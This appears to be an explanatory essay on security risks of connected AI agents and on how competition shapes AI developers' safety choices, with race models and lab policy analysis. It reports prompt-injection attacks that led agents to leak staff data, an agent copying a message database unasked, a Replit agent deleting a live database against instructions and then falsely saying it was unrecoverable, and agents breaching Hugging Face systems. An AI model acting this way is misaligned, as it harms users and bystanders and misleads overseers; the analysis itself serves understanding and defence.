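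Skilled testers have made such attacks work. In a 2025 test by outside researchers, a user asked ChatGPT to go through the day's emails for information about new employees, and one email contained hidden instructions to send staff details elsewhere. ChatGPT obeyed the email half the time, according to @IT's *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法 OpenAIが解説* (2026). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test in which experts from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker impersonate a user on websites where the user was logged in. Their attack also worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These rates measure how likely a well-made attack was to succeed against a particular version of a product. A user deciding whether to connect an inbox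 would most like to know how likely they are to encounter such an attack, which the rates don't measure.

### Why vendors sell agents they cannot fully secure

OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection will probably never disappear completely, and that the "agent mode" in its web browser, Atlas, increases the risk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that developers may never fully prevent such attacks, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*.

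OpenAI justifies selling agents anyway by comparing attacks on them to scams, which society reduces but never eliminates. In March 2026, as @IT describes, the company developed this into a design principle that developers should assume some attacks on an agent will succeed and should limit the damage. OpenAI compares this to a shop that limits the refunds its customer-service staff can give because a clever caller will sometimes fool them. Meta started from a similar assumption. Its staff had used Muse since early 2026, with access to their own inboxes and calendars, and Sheasha admits that this "didn't always work out as planned". Meta therefore keeps users' real passwords away from the agent and sends all the agent's contact with the outside world through a separate checkpoint, which the agent is not supposed to be able to override.

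This approach is sensible, but the protective layers can also fail. Researchers at the security firm NebuSec found a series of flaws that let them bypass Muse's checkpoint and access a user's stored credentials. Meta fixed the flaws before the researchers published, and TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports no evidence that criminals had used them.

The comparison with scams is also only partly right. An attack that works on one copy of an agent may work on millions, whereas a swindler has to fool each bank clerk separately. But the vendor can correct every copy at once, which a bank cannot do with its clerks.

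Vendors also have a commercial reason. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse makes a purchase from them. Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than the company's existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user.

Customers who want more protection can sometimes get it. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for organisations with especially strict security needs, and began to label some features "Elevated Risk". One label warns programmers who give the coding tool Codex network access, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026). *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mode turns off live browsing, agent mode and the research tool. Many people would buy an agent for these features, so few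 ordinary users are likely to switch the mode on.

Security warnings leave the decision with the user. In September an outside researcher reported a flaw in Muse that could have exposed a person's emails and files. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, an attacker had to get the user to send Muse a link to a malicious page and then click "allow" on a security notice. Meta lowered its rating of the flaw's severity and made the notice more prominent. A more prominent notice helps only if people read it, and people tend to approve requests more readily as they gain experience with an agent. The news did not visibly deter users. Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found*, and it passed 10 million users about a month after the report.

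### Harm to people who did not choose

A person who connects an inbox to an AI agent also gives it access to messages that other people wrote. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse's memory could fill up with details about its users' friends, relatives and contacts. This can happen without those people signing up for anything, and most will never know that the agent has their information.

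Jason Aten, a journalist at *Inc*, was testing Meta's AI agent, Muse, when it suggested that his texts with his podcast co-host about the new iPhone would make a good article. Aten had not given Muse permission to read his messages, but he found that it was copying the message database on his Mac. A Meta executive appeared to blame Aten, though it is unclear how the agent got access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. Aten could uninstall Muse, but his co-host, whose half of the conversation was also in the database, did not have that option.

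The same division of benefit and harm gives employees a reason to use AI tools their employer has not approved. A sales assistant who connects a personal agent to her work email might go home an hour earlier, while a leak would mainly hurt her employer and its customers. Connecting the agent takes a few clicks, but asking the IT department first might take weeks and end in a refusal. A ban does little to change these incentives if the company offers no approved tool that does the same job. Managers can face a similar temptation to connect a whole department's accounts, because they get credit for the faster work and the customers whose records are in those accounts have no say.

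### The Replit database

Agents can also do damage without any attacker. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. It then incorrectly told him that he could not restore the data.

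The agent could do this because it had permission to change the live database, and nothing in the system enforced Lemkin's instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate the databases customers use for development from the live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them. An agent can build and test an application just as well on a practice database, so the broad permission had added a serious risk and almost no benefit.

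### The case for connecting

Most people who connect an agent probably come to no harm. Researchers found the serious flaws in Muse and ChatGPT Agent before any criminal is known to have used them, and the companies fixed them quickly. This evidence is limited because Muse and Dots are only a few months old and a victim may never trace a stolen password back to an agent.

People also accept similar risks elsewhere. They keep all their passwords in one program, let budgeting apps read their bank accounts, and give human assistants the company credit card. It would be odd to call all of them reckless. A stranger can use an email to get an agent to do something its user didn't ask for, which normally can't happen with a budgeting app. Strangers can deceive human assistants too, and employers deal with that risk by limiting what an assistant may sign or spend.

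Similar limits on an agent can preserve much of its value. Tom's Guide recommends telling a Dot to draft emails but never to send them. Someone with 40 messages to answer might spend an hour reading them and writing replies, but only ten minutes checking and sending the agent's drafts. The user can also catch a reply that would embarrass her or reveal too much. This protection is incomplete, because an agent that browses the web can still send information out through the pages it requests.

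Withholding a permission is a stronger limit than typing a rule into a chat, the kind of instruction that failed Lemkin, because an agent cannot misuse a permission it doesn't have. Dots offers some controls of the stronger kind. Users can specify which actions a Dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). When a Dot has no assigned task and looks for ways to help, it can read from connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts.

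In *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, Gleb Tsipursky proposes something similar for businesses. A company would decide in advance how much an agent may do without human approval. An agent that helps run a telephone network, for example, could read the network's measurements and recommend changes, but could not reroute traffic, reset passwords or spend money without approval. Its permissions would also expire, so access granted for one project would not last for years. Tsipursky advises companies on adopting AI and wants them to adopt it faster. In his experience, strong safeguards help because people are more willing to use a system they trust.

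Narrow permissions are a bigger drawback when people want an agent to act while nobody is watching. A traveller who asks an agent to buy a cheap air ticket may lose the fare if it appears at three in the morning and the agent has to wait for her approval. She could let the agent spend up to $300 with one airline, which would limit her loss without waking her. But she would have to think of that limit and set it herself, and it is quicker to give the agent her card.

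## How does competition change a developer's choice?

A developer that delays connecting an AI system to the web, or to its customers' accounts, loses the income it would have earned in the meantime. If it has rivals, it may also lose customers to them. Suppose connecting a system would earn a developer $10 million, while its share of the expected harm is $20 million. Without rivals, it does better to wait. But if a rival has already connected its own agent and would take $15 million of the developer's existing business during the delay, connecting is worth $25 million, so the developer goes ahead even though the system is just as dangerous.

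Developers don't always lose this much by delaying. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes several advantages of moving first. An early company may secure scarce chips, data and researchers, and its customers may find it a nuisance to switch later. Someone who has spent a year teaching an agent her habits, for instance, would have to start again with another. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues accept that these benefits may be larger. Their argument that competition makes developers less cautious applies only where moving early brings an advantage.

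### "Someone else will do it"

A rival also changes how much harm a developer can prevent by holding back. The system in the earlier calculation had an expected harm of $200 million. If a competitor would sell the same customers an equally risky system, the expected harm is the same whether or not the first developer holds back. If the competitor is careless and its system is twice as likely to cause the accident, holding back raises the expected harm to $400 million. On this reasoning, even a developer that cares only about the public should connect its system. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, summarizes the argument as "if we don't build it, then they will" and disputes it.

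The argument holds only if the rival would completely replace the cautious developer. If the rival won only half of the customers, at the same risk per customer, holding back would prevent $100 million of expected harm. If the rival arrived a year later, people would have a year to find the flaws.

The argument also treats the rival's decision as fixed, but the rival may be preparing to connect only because it expects the first developer to do so. Each company can then correctly predict what the other will do and cite it as a reason to hurry, although both would rather wait. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing towards artificial general intelligence increases the chance that opponents will race too.

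### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution teams take when they compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions might include months of testing or keeping a system off the internet while it trains. They slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

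A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds safely, the outcome is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Enmity can be high without hatred, for example when a company would go bankrupt if it came second.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. The more precautions it takes, though, the easier it is for the laggard to overtake by taking fewer. To win, the laggard must set its own safety just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth s − d to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability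 s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the laggard. The laggard therefore prefers to overtake when

s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can keep its safety as high as d/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the laggard prefers to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for when everyone's capability is public.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can keep its safety at only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The risk falls because the laggard has less to fear from losing, even though the technology is the same.

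At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain from an agreement. The race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the laggard. If they agreed to let the leader take every precaution without being overtaken, these values would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the laggard would be tempted to break the agreement. It could beat a fully cautious leader with a safety level just under 0.7, a win worth almost 0.7 to it. The leader knows this and cuts its precautions in advance.

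### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also let capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum they call μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than recklessness. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, so differences in skill can be up to twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
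|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team facing four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions. The top two teams also tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, finding that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed.

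More surprisingly, two teams in this example take full precautions when they know nothing about their relative strength, but become dangerous once they can see how close they are. This finding depends on the model's details. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In that model, information can also reveal that rivals are far apart, and they then compete less. Public information was safer than private information unless a small lead made victory very likely.

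### When safer technology doesn't make the race safer

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that safety research can fail to reduce the danger of a race, or even increase it. In their model, two states can each deploy a new technology in its most powerful form, deploy a weaker form they understand better, or wait.

Suppose the weaker form has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful form has a 20% chance. Both states consider 20% too high and use the weaker form. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful form to 10%. Both states switch to it, partly because each fears that the other will use it first, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. The research makes the world safer only if it brings the risk of the powerful form below 2%.

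Economists call this response risk compensation. Something similar could happen with AI agents if a better defence against prompt injection persuaded vendors to let agents make payments unattended. The benefits of the more powerful technology may justify some extra risk. In a race, though, developers use it partly because they fear falling behind a rival, and when both use it, neither gains an advantage over the other.

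According to Stafford and his colleagues, safety research is more reliably useful when the competing developers are bitter enemies. Such rivals already deploy the most powerful version of their AI, so making it safer can only help.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, evenly matched teams are the most dangerous because the slightest cut in precautions decides the winner. Stafford and his colleagues find instead that a state slightly behind a bitter enemy can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, because it can win only by gambling on technology it barely understands. A state that has caught up can reach the same performance more safely.

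*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. In the experiment, 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

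The results didn't support the researchers' predictions that players would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and that people more willing to take risks would play unsafe more often. In further analysis, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was robust, but the effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not in another. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

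### Selection without strategy

In these models, developers cut their precautions because they think about their rivals. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition can reduce human control even if nobody reasons this way. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that each generation somewhat resembles the last, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems and the companies that use them meet all three conditions. Companies use AI differently, they copy what worked last year, and the more successful ones grow.

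Hendrycks gives an invented example of how this could happen. A company has staff check the work of its advertising AI. After a year without serious errors, the company drops the checks to save money. It then finds that a vague instruction to run a new campaign works better than a detailed one, and that the AI can carry out vague instructions more easily with a bank account and the power to hire people. Companies that refuse to give their AI this much freedom lose business to those that do.

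Selection could shift a market toward companies that delegate freely to AI, even if no company changes its policy. Suppose these companies start with 10% of the market and grow by 30% a year, while cautious companies grow by 10%. After 15 years, the companies that delegate freely would have about 58% of the market.

The result depends heavily on who bears the losses from accidents. If free delegation also destroys 15% of the first group's business each year, the group's growth falls from 30% to about 10.5%, and its advantage almost disappears. But if the accidents mainly hurt outsiders, the first group keeps most of its advantage. Selection therefore favours whatever makes a company grow under the existing rules, which may not be as much delegation as possible. Hendrycks proposes regulation and cooperation between institutions as ways to change what succeeds.

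### What the race models leave out

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race that ends when one competitor wins. The market for AI agents has looked different so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew very quickly in 2026, so a company that comes second can still do well. In the model, this means a lower e, and halving e doubles the safety that a leader can maintain, up to full safety. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. A company in such a race still has a reason to hurry, but no single release decides the race.

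The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous each choice is, whereas real developers have to guess and may cut safety without realising it. When there are several developers, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to act first, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

The model also leaves out customers and the legal system. Drug companies profit from being early too, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't abandon safety in the same way because buyers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. A drug company that skips its trials cannot legally sell the drug, so its rivals don't need to skip theirs. In 2019, Askell and colleagues expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, regulators struggle to keep up, and much of the harm may fall on people who aren't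 customers.

The model is too optimistic in one respect, though. In it, each team bears all the harm from a disaster, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution. A real developer that bears only a tenth of the harm might skip some precautions even without rivals.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, its most familiar name. Whether that name is right matters in practice, because trust can solve some races but not a true prisoner's dilemma.

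Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to connect a new agent now or wait a year for safety work. If both make the same choice, they share the market and each earns 5. If only one connects, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. An accident would hurt both companies, so each company's result is its earnings minus the expected cost of accidents, which is 1 if only one company connects and 2 if both do. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

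| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B connects |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A connects** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by connecting. The same is true for B, so both connect and get 3, although each would have got 5 if both had waited. Trust would not help, because A would get more by connecting even if it were certain that B would wait.

Now suppose the agents are more dangerous. If only one company connects, the expected cost of accidents is 4 for each company. If both connect, it rises only to 5, because the first connection has already created most of the danger.

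| Coordination game | B waits | B connects |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **A connects** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B waits, A now does better to wait as well. If B connects, A does better to connect, because waiting would cost it customers and prevent little of the danger. This is the "someone else will do it" argument, and here it is correct only if someone else really will. Both companies waiting is a stable outcome, and so is both companies connecting. If A thinks that B will wait with probability q, A should wait when

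5q − 2(1 − q) > 4q, or q > 2/3.

A company that is 60% sure of its rival will therefore connect, although both would prefer to wait.

Askell and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to identify what makes cooperation easier. Trust raises q. The required level of trust falls if companies gain more from shared caution, lose more from shared recklessness, gain less by betraying a cautious rival, or lose less by being cautious alone. For example, if a company's reputation for caution kept some of its customers and improved its result from being cautious alone from −2 to −1, it would need to be only 50% sure that its rival would wait. Cooperation is easier still when companies face each other repeatedly, because a company that breaks an understanding this year can expect retaliation next year. Companies can cooperate on safety in this way while still competing over everything else.

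Askell and colleagues also think it important for companies to know that their rivals share their concerns. There is now public evidence that many do. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. In September, Pachocki called racing at all costs "absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements suggest that the signatories would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced. But players prefer shared caution in both tables, so we can't tell from the statements which game the companies are in. That depends on whether a company would still go ahead if it were sure its rivals would wait.

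### Is a race that nobody survives worth winning?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a coordination game of the kind in the second table. States that expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to risk a great-power war or the loss of control over the AI. A state that puts its own survival first would then prefer a shared halt to winning the race. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that participants could escape the race in a similar way if they come to understand that it is a "suicide race".

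Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested this idea with a model of two states in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause even if they don't trust each other. If they fear it too little, both race. In between, each state's best choice may be to match the other's (a coordination game), or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. Racing is hardest to avoid in the model when the two states are almost level. Some of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but they don't claim that a pause is always rational.

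The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* helps explain why. At an enmity of 1, its teams consider a disaster no worse than losing to a rival. Suppose a disaster instead harms every team by an extra K. By the same steps as before, the leader can now hold its safety at d(1 + K)/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, an extra harm of 1 doubles the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6, and an extra harm of about 2.3 is enough for full safety. But if the teams are level, d is 0 and the safety is also 0, however bad the disaster. Each team can win by being very slightly less careful than the other, which adds almost no risk, and many such steps leave no precautions.

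Knowing that nobody would survive the race therefore does not always stop it. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find something similar for companies. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving it has a negative expected value. A firm could rationally do this if it expected to be worse off with a rival's system than with its own.

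Evenly matched competitors have a better chance of avoiding disaster if they can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

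The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a constant rate of disaster. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because each earns more by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain a safe pace but not constant racing. Between these values, they can sustain either, and they face a coordination problem. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, this happens at rates between 0.5 and 1. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of danger that the public would not accept.

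In the middle range, each firm keeps to the safe pace because it expects its rival to start racing if it speeds up itself. This deters cheating only if the rival can detect it. If a firm can hide its progress for six months, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival reacts. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to the Precipice* finds nearly the opposite, that information makes a race more dangerous. Teams in its model choose their precautions only once, so knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners, and they can't respond to what the rival does. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so openness about unreleased models is more useful to them than the older paper implies.

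## What have AI companies done under competitive pressure?

On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard, and the next day Microsoft unveiled one for its search engine, Bing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a little over two months earlier. Microsoft's chatbot could search the web, which ChatGPT could not yet do, so companies were already competing partly on what their models could access.

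There is fairly good evidence that competition hurried Google, because it already had the technology. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had announced in 2021 but had let only a limited number of people try. The main change since then was that a competitor, OpenAI, had a popular product, ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, and Google might have acted on that even if OpenAI had not threatened its business.

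Microsoft was more open about its motive. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft limited conversations with the chatbot to five turns because long exchanges had produced threats and declarations of love. It said very long sessions could confuse the model. Both companies had started with restricted groups of users, which helped keep such mistakes small.

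### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparing for severe risks at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, OpenAI explained that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. Automated tests would cover the routine checks, and experts would continue to do slower "deep dives".

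A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, which would take a team of people weeks. But the automated tests measure only proxies for a dangerous ability. For example, they might test whether a model can answer difficult questions about viruses, while a deep dive could include a laboratory study of what people can do with the model's help.

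OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires every model it covers to take automated tests before release. If the results are low enough, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior safety staff, can decide that no further testing is necessary. A company in a hurry could therefore skip the slower deep-dive test without breaking its own rules.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't establish why it wanted to release models more often. Pressure from rivals may have been a reason, but a company with no rivals would also want to sell a better model sooner.

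### Telling rivalry from confidence

Competition causes a release only if the company would have decided differently without rivals. Speed alone is poor evidence of this, because a company confident in its product will also ship it quickly.

The most useful evidence that rivalry drove a release is something a merely confident company would rarely do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks rivalry and simple confidence are equally likely explanations for a release. If companies ship quickly in 90% of rivalry cases and 70% of confidence cases, learning that a release was quick raises the probability of rivalry from 50% to only 56%. If companies overrule their own safety testers in 30% of rivalry cases and 5% of confidence cases, learning that a company did so raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

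Evidence of this kind includes Google's change of mind about LaMDA, a launch date moved earlier after a rival's announcement, and a safety rule weakened when a rival behaves badly. Companies' own explanations are less reliable. Executives launching a product would rather praise it than admit they fear a competitor, and those withdrawing a safety promise have an incentive to blame competitors because it makes the decision look unavoidable.

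The same caution applies to the industry's July 2026 request for help with slowing down. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that the signatories warned of intense competitive pressure on any company that tried to slow down alone. They are well placed to know, but they were also using that pressure as one of their main arguments for government action.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

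Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a rule about what the company may do when a rival is less careful. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical one.

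If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's reasoning, a form of the "someone else will do it" argument, is that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it.

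The clause could affect how tightly OpenAI contains its agents. The framework lists several safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might cause harm on its own initiative, including denying it the access and permissions it would need to do so. In principle, a rival's poorly contained agent could therefore become a reason for OpenAI to give its own agent more access.

In practice, that would be hard to justify under OpenAI's conditions. The clause makes more sense for deliberate misuse. If a rival's model will help anyone make a biological weapon, an attacker whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's instead. OpenAI's refusals then prevent little harm, so relaxing them might add little.

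Each poorly contained agent, however, adds its own chance of an accident. Suppose a rival's agent has a 4% chance of causing a disaster in a year and OpenAI's has an independent 1% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5%. If OpenAI loosened its restrictions until its own agent had a 3% chance, it would still be more careful than its rival, but the total would rise to about 7%. OpenAI's conditions rule out such a meaningful increase in overall risk.

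Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI had anticipated the worry about a race to the bottom, and gave it as the reason for promising to stay more protective than the rival. But that promise requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The main protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

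Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't require a public announcement in this case, so outsiders may not learn how much a rival's conduct mattered.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not used the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability. The company was also responding to a breach in July, when its agents broke into the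 systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It does not appear to have published a replacement since, so the 2025 clause probably still applies.

OpenAI made its safety rules more cautious as it rewrote them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power, a substantial increase for a company competing for that resource. The main reason OpenAI gave was the growing ability of its own models.

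### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than OpenAI and changed what it had promised to do if it could not make a model safe. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptably low. A footnote similar to OpenAI's clause said Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold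 without equivalent ones.

Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

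The company still promises to delay in some circumstances involving what it calls "highly capable" models, which could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. The last row of the table describes a case these promises don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
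| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the rivals' safety, and delay if necessary |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No specific promise to delay |

As in the race models, a company with a large lead can take precautions and still stay ahead. The second row is the cooperative strategy in a coordination game, but it depends on every relevant rival being careful too. If there were four rivals and each had an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be about 41%.

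Anthropic can still pause in the other cases, and the current policy commits it to "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic (2026) made its freedom to pause explicit in April, after readers of the February version found the wording unclear. Anthropic can also go ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, but the policy makes that decision harder to hide. If it does so when it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk, it must explain the comparison in a published risk report. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report.

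Anthropic calls the underlying difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, they will set the pace and the careful developer will lose its ability to do useful safety research. This argument is reasonable for a long pause in a close race. It is weaker for a short delay, which might lose Anthropic some customers but would hardly end its research. Anthropic weakened the promise because it expected this pressure, though it admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

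Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons besides competition in its announcement of the new policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial left the real danger unclear, and newer models had appeared by the time such studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to protect a model from the most capable states.

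In other statements, Anthropic put more weight on rivals. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had an incentive to blame its rivals, but the text of the policy supports this explanation. The policy makes Anthropic's promises depend more heavily on whether its competitors are careful, which would have been unnecessary if the company had been worried only about unclear tests.

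Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders accused Anthropic of breaking its word, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He adds that other companies can now ask why they should promise what Anthropic could not. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more balanced but also raises the concern that other companies may use the change to weaken their own commitments.

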